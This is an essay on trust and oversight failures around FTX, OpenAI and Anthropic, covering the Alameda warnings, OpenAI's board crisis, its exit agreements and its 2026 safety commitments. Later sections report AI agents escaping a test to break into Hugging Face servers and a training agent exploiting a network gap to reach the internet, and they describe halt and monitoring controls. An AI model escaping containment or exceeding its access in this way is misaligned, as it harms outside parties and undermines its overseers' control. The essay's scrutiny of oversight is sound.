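FTX's largest commitment to AI was its investment in Anthropic. In April 2022 Anthropic announced that it had raised $580 million in a round led by Bankman-Fried, with about $500 million coming from his companies. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay creditors. The stake is the obvious example of the sound investments that Bankman-Fried wanted the jury to hear about. It also shows why the court's reasoning matters, because a customer whose deposit is invested without his knowledge has lost control of his money even if the investment succeeds.

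Bankman-Fried's frugal public image also helped him. Journalists described a billionaire who drove an old car and slept on a beanbag by his desk, but he lived in a Bahamas penthouse that had cost tens of millions of dollars. Some visitors from the movement presumably saw the penthouse, and a few of them could have corrected the story. His willingness to let a false story about his own life spread was a reason to check what he told people about his business.

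### The 2018 dispute at Alameda

Trouble at Alameda began within months. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that the firm did not know how much money it had and lacked a clear record of its trades. She said Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more trades and transfers than anyone could account for. Other executives believed he had agreed to take 40% control of the firm and then broken that agreement. Two people with knowledge of the matter said he had registered himself as its only owner.

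In early April 2018, four executives, including Mac Aulay, called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Alameda's Berkeley office. They had prepared a document accusing him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. It included the line "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive, and threatened to leave if he refused. He sat in silence, walked out, and returned the next day to say he was staying. All four resigned, along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees. Mac Aulay, an Australian whose visa depended on her job, had to leave the United States.

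Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Four people who knew of these conversations told TIME that the warnings began in the weeks before the confrontation and went on for months afterwards. The warnings covered Bankman-Fried's honesty, his seizure of the whole company and his relationships with subordinates. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019.

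The news spread well beyond the people Mac Aulay called. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, recalls in *A personal reflection on SBF* that several friends told him in early 2018 about a major conflict and a mass departure at Alameda. A commenter on the forum post *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* wrote that the basic facts had circulated widely among the movement's leaders and that some members of the Future Fund team knew them. The same commenter said most of those who left had signed non-disclosure agreements in exchange for severance pay, which would have made the details hard for others to learn.

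### What the movement's leaders did

Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reports that CEA's trustees considered claims of unethical business practices at Alameda that year and took no action. The source is one unnamed person with knowledge of the discussions, and Bankman-Fried had invested in Semafor, though the story was unfavourable to him. He was a trustee of CEA's American arm in 2018, and TIME saw emails from late that year in which senior figures debated whether he should stay on the board. In one, somebody wrote that MacAskill had dismissed worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor".

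CEA also carried out an internal investigation in 2019 into matters involving Alameda, and MacAskill conducted part of it, according to one person the investigators contacted. If so, a close friend of Bankman-Fried's helped investigate him. Bankman-Fried left CEA's board that year, and CEA did not answer TIME's questions about why. FTX opened that spring, and the movement continued to support him publicly.

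TIME's sources offer several explanations for this. Some said that the leaders treated the dispute as an ordinary start-up quarrel, or as one person's word against another's. Bouscal remembers concluding, after Mac Aulay spoke to MacAskill by phone, that he had taken Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened Tara". Bouscal heard only Mac Aulay's account of the call and is her close friend and former partner, so this is weak evidence of what MacAskill said. A senior member of the movement told TIME that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics from her time at CEA. As with Harry Markopolos's warnings to the SEC, people's opinions of the person giving the warning seem to have affected how seriously they took it.

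However, the leaders had more evidence than two people's conflicting stories. Four of the firm's managers and about half of its staff had resigned at the same time. Many were committed effective altruists giving up work they had taken on for moral reasons. Because they had seen the firm from the inside, their resignations were better evidence than ten friends repeating what one of them had heard. The resignations did not show that Bankman-Fried was a criminal, but they justified asking for the firm's financial accounts.

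Other people kept quiet out of fear. One early employee who said nothing at the time told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and his friendship with MacAskill discouraged anyone who wanted to work in it later from speaking up. Someone who did speak up recalled Bankman-Fried saying that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over his critics. The only source for this remark is that person's recollection, but the prediction would have been accurate, given what happened to Mac Aulay's warnings.

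MacAskill kept vouching for Bankman-Fried. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him, offering to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill explains that Bankman-Fried thought Twitter would be a profitable investment, and that he himself only wanted to let the two men talk. He doesn't claim to have held a strong view on the business case. But Musk had asked about Bankman-Fried's character, and was relying on someone who had heard at least three warnings about it.

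MacAskill and Beckstead did not give TIME their side, citing an independent investigation that was still under way, and Karnofsky did not respond. Nobody has accused any of them of a crime.

### What the warnings could have revealed

None of the people who warned the movement in 2018 and 2019 say they reported a specific crime or foresaw a fraud on FTX's scale. They could not have known about the theft of customer deposits, because FTX did not yet exist when most of them left, and prosecutors say the fraud began in 2019. But they made claims that someone with authority could have tested at the time.

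| What colleagues alleged in 2018 | How someone could have tested it |
|---|---|
| He agreed to 40% control and made himself sole owner | Compare the written agreement with the company's registration |
| Alameda couldn't account for its trades and transfers | Ask for accounts that match bank and exchange records |
| He misreported numbers and hid poor results from investors | Ask Ding and Tallinn what he had told them, and compare it with the trading records |
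| He had inappropriate relationships with subordinates | Interview the people who had resigned, in private |

CEA had no legal right to Alameda's records, but its trustees could have asked Bankman-Fried for them as a condition of his staying on the board, and a refusal would have been informative. Ding and Tallinn had more power because they had funded Alameda.

Readers of MacAskill's post still disagree about how bad the 2018 allegations were. Bouscal had told TIME that Bankman-Fried made no distinction between the firm's capital and its trading capital. One reader called this a typical sign of fraud and said lying to investors is close to proof of it. Another replied that a firm trading with its own money doesn't need to keep the two separate, so the mess suggested incompetence. Either reading should have worried anyone who knew of the allegations in 2019, when Bankman-Fried, who reportedly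 could not say how much money he had, began holding the public's deposits.

Some leaders saw a danger, though mostly to the movement's image. According to the New Yorker, a member of a private channel for the movement's leaders wrote, before the collapse, that Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles and might get much worse. The writer called this a "major PR vulnerability" and assumed that people working on public relations were dealing with it, but did not ask whether Bankman-Fried deserved the reputation.

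### Could anyone have known?

Many people in the movement answered that professionals had missed the fraud too. FTX raised about $2 billion from outside investors, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia and $100 million each from SoftBank and a Canadian teachers' pension fund. Journalists admired Bankman-Fried, and politicians accepted his donations. The best evidence for this defence comes from people with more at risk than the investors. Professional traders kept much of their capital on FTX and some employees kept their savings there, yet most of them did not find any trouble. In March 2022 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds within the year at 1.3%.

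Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer active in the movement, whose pay may have come partly from an FTX grant, answered this argument shortly after the collapse. He agreed that the warning signs critics often cited, such as FTX's young founders and Bahamas offices, proved little. But he thought the movement had much more at stake than the investors. A venture capital firm expects many of its investments to fail, and the most it can lose is what it put in. FTX was one of effective altruism's two main sources of money, and charities had made plans that depended on it. The movement had also staked its reputation, which could end up worse than before. Venture capitalists also compete for fashionable companies, so an investor who takes a month to check one may lose the deal.

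Another forum member objected that having more to lose does not help anybody to predict a fraud. The two points are compatible, and a little arithmetic shows how. A check is worth making if:

p × d × L > c

A check on a donor is worth making if the expected saving exceeds the cost. The expected saving is the chance that the donor is a fraud, times the chance that the check reveals enough to act on, times the loss that acting in time would avoid. Kaufman's argument is about the size of that loss, while his critic's is about the chance that a check would work. If the chance of fraud is Metaculus's 1.3%, the avoidable loss is $100 million, and a check has a one in four chance of working, the expected saving is 0.013 × 0.25 × $100 million = $325,000, which would pay for a full-time investigator for a year. If the check had only a one in a hundred chance of working, the expected saving would be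 $13,000, and the investigator would not be worth hiring.

So the disagreement depends largely on whether a check by effective altruists could have worked. They had no access to FTX's code or bank accounts, and Bankman-Fried was very unlikely to show them Alameda's secret exemption. But the people who had resigned from Alameda were their friends and colleagues, so they could have learned things that outsiders could not. MacAskill now thinks that pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a bit, and that knowing how FTX was run would have helped much more. FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. A donor's adviser could have asked about all three without accusing anyone, much as investors could have asked who audited Madoff.

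The answers would have given charities enough reason not to build their budgets around FTX or let Bankman-Fried speak for the movement, even without proving theft. One forum member compared such precautions to wearing a seat belt, which people can do without predicting a crash. Sequoia, however, could have asked the same questions and invested anyway.

A practical objection to vetting rich donors is that they may feel insulted and take their money elsewhere. The risk is real, but it varies by donor. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation files public tax returns that list its assets and show how much they have irrevocably committed to charity. Bankman-Fried's fortune was new, held in private companies in a poorly regulated industry, and still his to spend. Checking Moskovitz and Tuna as hard as Bankman-Fried would have wasted effort.

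### MacAskill's lessons and his critics

MacAskill wrote in 2024 that he had been too trusting and too quick to assume that anyone on the movement's side must be honest, and he described a "crazy halo effect" around Bankman-Fried. Before advising the Future Fund, he had asked a successful cryptocurrency investor from outside the movement about Bankman-Fried. The investor answered, "He is a god." MacAskill thinks many people mistakenly believed, as he did, that the 2018 misgivings had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured since. FTX's apparent success must have made that easier to believe, as Wincapita's payments did for its members, although a rising valuation is not evidence of honest accounting.

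He also argues that effective altruists are probably about as likely to commit crimes as other people like them, and that nobody should expect good people to make up for bad governance. He had heard only praise for the character of Nishad Singh, an FTX executive who pleaded guilty to fraud. He warns against relying on investors or the financial press to find frauds, because it often isn't in their interest to look.

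MacAskill compared ethics to speed limits, suggesting that effective altruists should now drive at 30 miles an hour where everyone else does 35. One commenter replied that most of them had always driven carefully enough, and that the failure lay with those who watched Bankman-Fried do 60 and did not stop him. The commenter's account seems closer to what happened in 2018, when the people who objected lost their jobs and those with influence did little.

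Readers also argued about whether the movement was only a victim. One advised it to say that Bankman-Fried had defrauded it along with everyone else. Another answered that it had contributed staff, money and a moral outlook that judged actions by their consequences, and that effective altruists had committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history. That figure depends almost entirely on FTX, so it cannot show that the movement produces fraudsters. The evidence about Bankman-Fried's outlook is somewhat better. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying or stealing fitted into that view. She was hoping for a lighter sentence, but she had worked with him for years. MacAskill responds that effective altruism is compatible with many moral views, and that even strict utilitarians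 have strong reasons to be honest. He admits he used to treat this as an afterthought when presenting the movement's ideas.

### The official inquiries

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) is the only report by a public regulator on how the movement handled FTX's money. The commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK, CEA's parent charity in Britain, in December 2022. Two of the charity's trustees had roles at FTX's charitable arm, one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The commission does not name them, but Beckstead was the chief executive and MacAskill the adviser.

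The commission found that these double roles made it unclear whether the two men were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time. The charity had rules on conflicts of interest but trained nobody in them, and it did not require new trustees to declare possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before the collapse. Its staff did not follow its financial procedures or regularly review them as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

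The inquiry also found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX money went unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. After the bankruptcy, the trustees without links to FTX quickly set the FTX money aside, took legal advice and excluded the two trustees with links from the decisions. The charity later returned about $4.2 million. The two excluded trustees resigned, and Effective Ventures has since changed how it is governed.

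Those findings are fair to the charity on the questions the commission asked, which were about the safety of its assets and how its trustees ran it. The published report does not cover the 2018 warnings or why the movement's leaders kept endorsing Bankman-Fried.

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. In December 2023, it published a summary saying that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew about the fraud. It did not publish the report itself, so outsiders cannot see whom Mintz interviewed, what those people said about 2018, or how the lawyers judged those accounts. The finding about the fraud matters, but few critics had claimed that MacAskill or his colleagues knew that FTX was stealing.

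The investigation also delayed any public explanation. MacAskill had a blog post ready in March 2023, but he says Mintz told him it would consider resigning if he published it, because his account might influence other witnesses. His own lawyers had advised silence from the start. He later wrote that he still felt "pretty clueless" about what he should have done. One reader thought the legal advice had protected the movement, while another argued that a movement looks guiltier when it keeps protesting its innocence without showing evidence. The lawyers' caution is understandable, since a careless sentence could have brought lawsuits on people who had done nothing wrong. But the lawyers were there to protect their clients, and nobody was responsible for telling the rest of the movement what had gone wrong.

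Charities that had received FTX grants also had to decide whether to keep stolen money, a question Crista Ministries had raised after New Era. Effective Ventures' British and American charities settled with the bankruptcy estate for about $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, had announced within weeks of the collapse that it would return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

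### Trust after the collapse

In December 2022, CEA and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, surveyed effective altruists. Satisfaction with the community had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. Over 30% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, though most still trusted its organisations.

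This reaction was milder than investors' flight from honest advisers after Madoff's arrest, but the survey probably understates the damage. People who had already left in disgust were less likely to answer. TIME's investigation also came out three months later, so most respondents judged the leaders before they could read in detail how many warnings those leaders had received.

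## OpenAI: what insiders knew and could say

OpenAI seemed to offer outsiders better protection than FTX had. Its founders put a nonprofit board above the business, with power to dismiss the chief executive. Many of its staff also worried about AI safety and seemed likely to speak up. Both protections have worked badly since 2023. The disputes at OpenAI concern candour, changed promises and the treatment of critics, and none involves a finding of fraud.

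### Safety donors and a board with power

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The disclosure let readers discount Open Philanthropy's opinion of OpenAI, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest. A newcomer who joined OpenAI because safety people had backed it was relying partly on a few friends' opinion of one another.

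In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise the money it needed for computers, and Microsoft later invested billions. The nonprofit's board kept control, and OpenAI warned investors that its mission came before their profits. By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy; and Tasha McCauley, a trustee of the effective altruist charity Effective Ventures. These three held no shares in OpenAI, but they were part-time and learned much of what they knew about the company from Altman, the chief executive they were supposed to supervise.

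### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Their public statement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board. The directors gave no examples, either in the statement or to the staff who asked for them over the following days.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On the night of November 21, Altman agreed to terms for his return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and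 Larry Summers.

Toner gave examples six months later in a podcast interview. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. She also accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI. According to Toner, the directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to undermine them as soon as he suspected anything. Taylor replied that he was disappointed she was still revisiting these issues, and pointed to an outside review.

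The law firm WilmerHale had carried out that review for the new board, which published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and looked at more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, that the board had acted within its discretion, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also concluded that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision. They criticised the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

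The summary is consistent with Altman having misled the directors, so it vindicates him less than his supporters suggested. It also conflicts with Toner's account less than it appears to. A director who thinks the chief executive has misdescribed a safety process may call that a problem of honesty, and a lawyer could accurately record that product safety was not the cause. Only the detailed findings could show what Altman told the board and whether it was true, and OpenAI did not publish them. Effective Ventures also did not publish the detailed findings of the Mintz report on FTX.

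### Sutskever's testimony

More came out after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. His lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. Sutskever testified that he had prepared a 52-page memo for the three outside directors at their request. It opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had sent it as a disappearing e-mail because he feared it would leak, and had not shown it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

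The board had documents, but Sutskever said most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had believed what she told him without checking all of it. She had heard one claim, about why Altman left an earlier job, from another executive, and Sutskever never asked that executive about it. He said the episode taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge, and he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

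None of this makes the memo wrong. Murati worked with Altman every day and was better placed than almost anyone to know how he behaved. But a director reading its 52 pages would naturally assume they contained many separate pieces of evidence, when much of that evidence depended on her alone. The board made Murati interim chief executive, but within days she signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. The directors then lacked the public support of their most important source, and they could hardly name her.

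Effective altruism's leaders had first-hand witnesses against Bankman-Fried in 2018 and did little. OpenAI's directors acted, but they had not tested their evidence and had no version they could publish. If they had hired an outside law firm in October 2023, the staff would have had findings to argue about instead of a one-sentence explanation. Toner objects that Altman would have heard about an inquiry and stopped it. This is a serious objection, since he got his own dismissal reversed in five days.

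The episode also drew new scrutiny to OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that his doubts about its culture had begun before the crisis. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what could be published. In April 2025, former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #53*). The next month, OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control. It completed the restructuring that October.

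### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper explained why so few former employees had criticised OpenAI. People leaving the company received an agreement that banned them from ever disparaging it and from revealing that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Kokotajlo refused, and said he had expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

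The agreements did more harm than an ordinary confidentiality clause. Companies commonly forbid former staff to reveal trade secrets, but OpenAI's terms also covered opinions based entirely on public information. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell why people were quiet. Suppose twenty safety researchers leave a lab and ten have serious worries they would share if free to. If nine of the ten sign, the public hears from one unhappy researcher out of twenty and concludes that the other nineteen are reasonably content. Wincapita's investors made a similar mistake when they took the regulator's silence for approval. Alameda's departing staff had also reportedly signed non-disclosure agreements, in exchange for severance pay, but people leaving OpenAI stood to lose something they already owned.

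Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents from 2023 that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. This weakens his account but doesn't prove that he knew, because executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read. OpenAI removed the terms, told former employees it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

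OpenAI never carried out the threat, but the threat still worked as long as people believed the company might act on it. Nobody outside could know how many warnings people withheld in the meantime.

Some staff had raised concerns internally. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team (alignment means making AI systems do what their developers intend), wrote a memo arguing that the company protected its technology poorly against foreign spies, and he shared it with the board after a security incident. By his account, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8*, the personnel department then gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, officially for a leak. Aschenbrenner said the leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo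 was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning. The company denied that the concerns he took to the board had led to his departure.

In a July 2024 letter from Senator Schatz's office, five senators asked Altman to describe OpenAI's policies against retaliation and its channels for whistleblowers, including whom those channels report to. The reporting line matters because a complaint about the chief executive does little good if it goes to someone he can fire.

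### Twenty percent of what?

The senators also asked about a promise on computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over those four years. The promise looks easy to check because it contains a number and a deadline.

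But the wording allows several readings. Imagine that a lab has 100,000 chips in the first year and doubles its fleet every year, to 800,000 in the fourth. Over the four years it has 1.5 million chip-years to spend, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year. Safety research would get very different amounts depending on what the promise means:

| Reading of the promise | Chip-years for safety | Share of the four-year total |
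|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's output from the original chips, spread over four years | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the original chips, running for all four years | 80,000 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of all the lab's computing | 300,000 | 20% |

The largest figure is fifteen times the smallest. An outsider would also need to know how many chips OpenAI had in July 2023 and how it used each one afterwards, and OpenAI published neither.

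In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power. Unnamed people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that month that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That July he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

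Altman presented this as the promise OpenAI had made the year before, but it was different. The new version could be more generous, because it no longer seemed limited to the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It could also be easier to meet, since routine safety testing of commercial products might count towards it. OpenAI may have met one version and missed the other. A yearly figure from an outside accountant, with a definition of safety work, would have settled the matter at little cost.

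### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Redwood Research, another research group, also published a report. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and given the investigators data on only one week of the operation.

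At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the company denies that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. It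 has not made the specific violations public.

The three responded with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and with posts of their own:

- **Korbak** said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
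- **Balesni** believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working on commitments to keep advanced models' behaviour open to monitoring, and the letter states that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The letter also denies that they leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site that published an article on the subject in September.

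These accounts contradict each other less than the headlines imply. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have sent METR something that OpenAI's rules prohibited, in which case both sides are describing the same e-mails. OpenAI has the records that would show what he sent, whether anyone had approved it, and whether the company punishes similar lapses by staff in other departments. METR knows what it received, and the IT department's files should show whether Wang made her request. Until someone independent examines this evidence, both OpenAI's claim of misconduct and the researchers' claim of retaliation remain disputed.

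In Aschenbrenner's case too, the company cited mishandled information and he cited safety. Two such cases don't show that OpenAI uses its information rules as a pretext. Staff who work with outside evaluators have more chances to break those rules, so even a fair company might dismiss more of them. But fair dismissals may have much the same effect on colleagues as unfair ones. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The letter's writers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting auditors' access. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

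### What OpenAI promised in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, explains how the company tries to keep its strongest models under control from training to public release. The most detailed press account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. During research, when nobody yet knows how well a model will behave, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It then lets its own staff use the model, which can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. During internal use and after public release, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on filters that block dangerous requests. A model has to pass a safety review before internal use and again before public release.

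One of OpenAI's commitments is a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure doesn't include the time before someone gives the order, which can be much longer. In an earlier incident, on September 20, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has tried to shorten this delay by automatically stopping a job whenever monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

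Outsiders can check some of these commitments much more easily than others:

| OpenAI's commitment | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Train its strongest models without internet access | OpenAI's description, and any escape that damages somebody else's systems |
| Stop output within 35 seconds of an order | Nothing, unless an observer witnesses a test |
| Monitor all use of these models in research and by staff | OpenAI's description, and whatever its assessors may publish |
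| Hold a safety review before each stage | Usually only the result, when OpenAI releases a model |
| Publish test results with its most advanced models | Whether it published them, though mostly not the tests themselves |
| Have outsiders test the most capable models before release | Whether the testers confirm that they did |
| Investigate failures and disclose them where appropriate | The failures it discloses |

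*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI revealed six further incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting them. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can now propose that OpenAI publish an incident. Disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes as a group of the company's own leaders. Under the framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The disclosure policy also depends on employees being willing to come forward, a few weeks after three of their colleagues lost their jobs.

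OpenAI's plans for safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that an activity is safe enough, are less settled. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". That is a fair description of an immature method, but it isn't a commitment anyone can hold OpenAI to.

Part of OpenAI's safety practice is backed by law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework tied to Californian and European requirements, and noted that its internal practices go beyond what the law demands. OpenAI can rewrite those additional practices.

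### Assessors inside the building

Letting outsiders in is the best prospect of checking the rest. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside the company. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

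Apollo's team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that Apollo may tell the public about the limits on its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the detailed terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. An employee could therefore warn Apollo about a problem, and the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

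Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The charge of overpromising is easy to support, because Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees that the terms fall short. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is too early to conclude that OpenAI wanted to abandon the pledge, since the programme has barely begun. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

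Transluce will take no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access the company refused. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish its results on such models. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found the same behaviour in a similar internal model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings, but it could not tell Hugging Face.

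## Anthropic: how its safety promises have been checked

Many people in the AI safety community who lost faith in OpenAI put more hope in Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, after Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, repeatedly lost arguments at OpenAI about safety and commercial pressure. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were early investors, and FTX bought its large non-voting stake later. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025. That November Joe Carlsmith also left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He had led the funder's research into how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, and he now helps design Claude's character. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, notes that he showed the announcement to both organisations' communications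 staff before publishing it, but wrote it only on his own behalf.

Anthropic plays down these ties. Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism," and said she did not identify with the term. But people in the movement could easily read an investment by Tallinn as a sign of approval. The forum writer Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic largely because he did not want to signal approval. Tallinn has written that the same worry made him hesitate, and that he discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the time.

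No court or regulator has found that Anthropic committed fraud. The disputes about the company concern an assurance that may never have been a promise, a written promise it withdrew, a governing body with uncertain powers, and reports that outsiders can only partly verify.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some early supporters understood that Anthropic would stay close behind the most capable AI models without pushing the frontier, so that it could study dangerous systems without speeding up the race to build them. A remark by Moskovitz is the best-known evidence that Anthropic's leaders gave this impression. Some employees have reportedly agreed in private that this was implied. Anthropic's defenders reply that an implication is much weaker than a commitment, and that wishful thinking in the AI safety community, including at Anthropic, could explain most of this impression.

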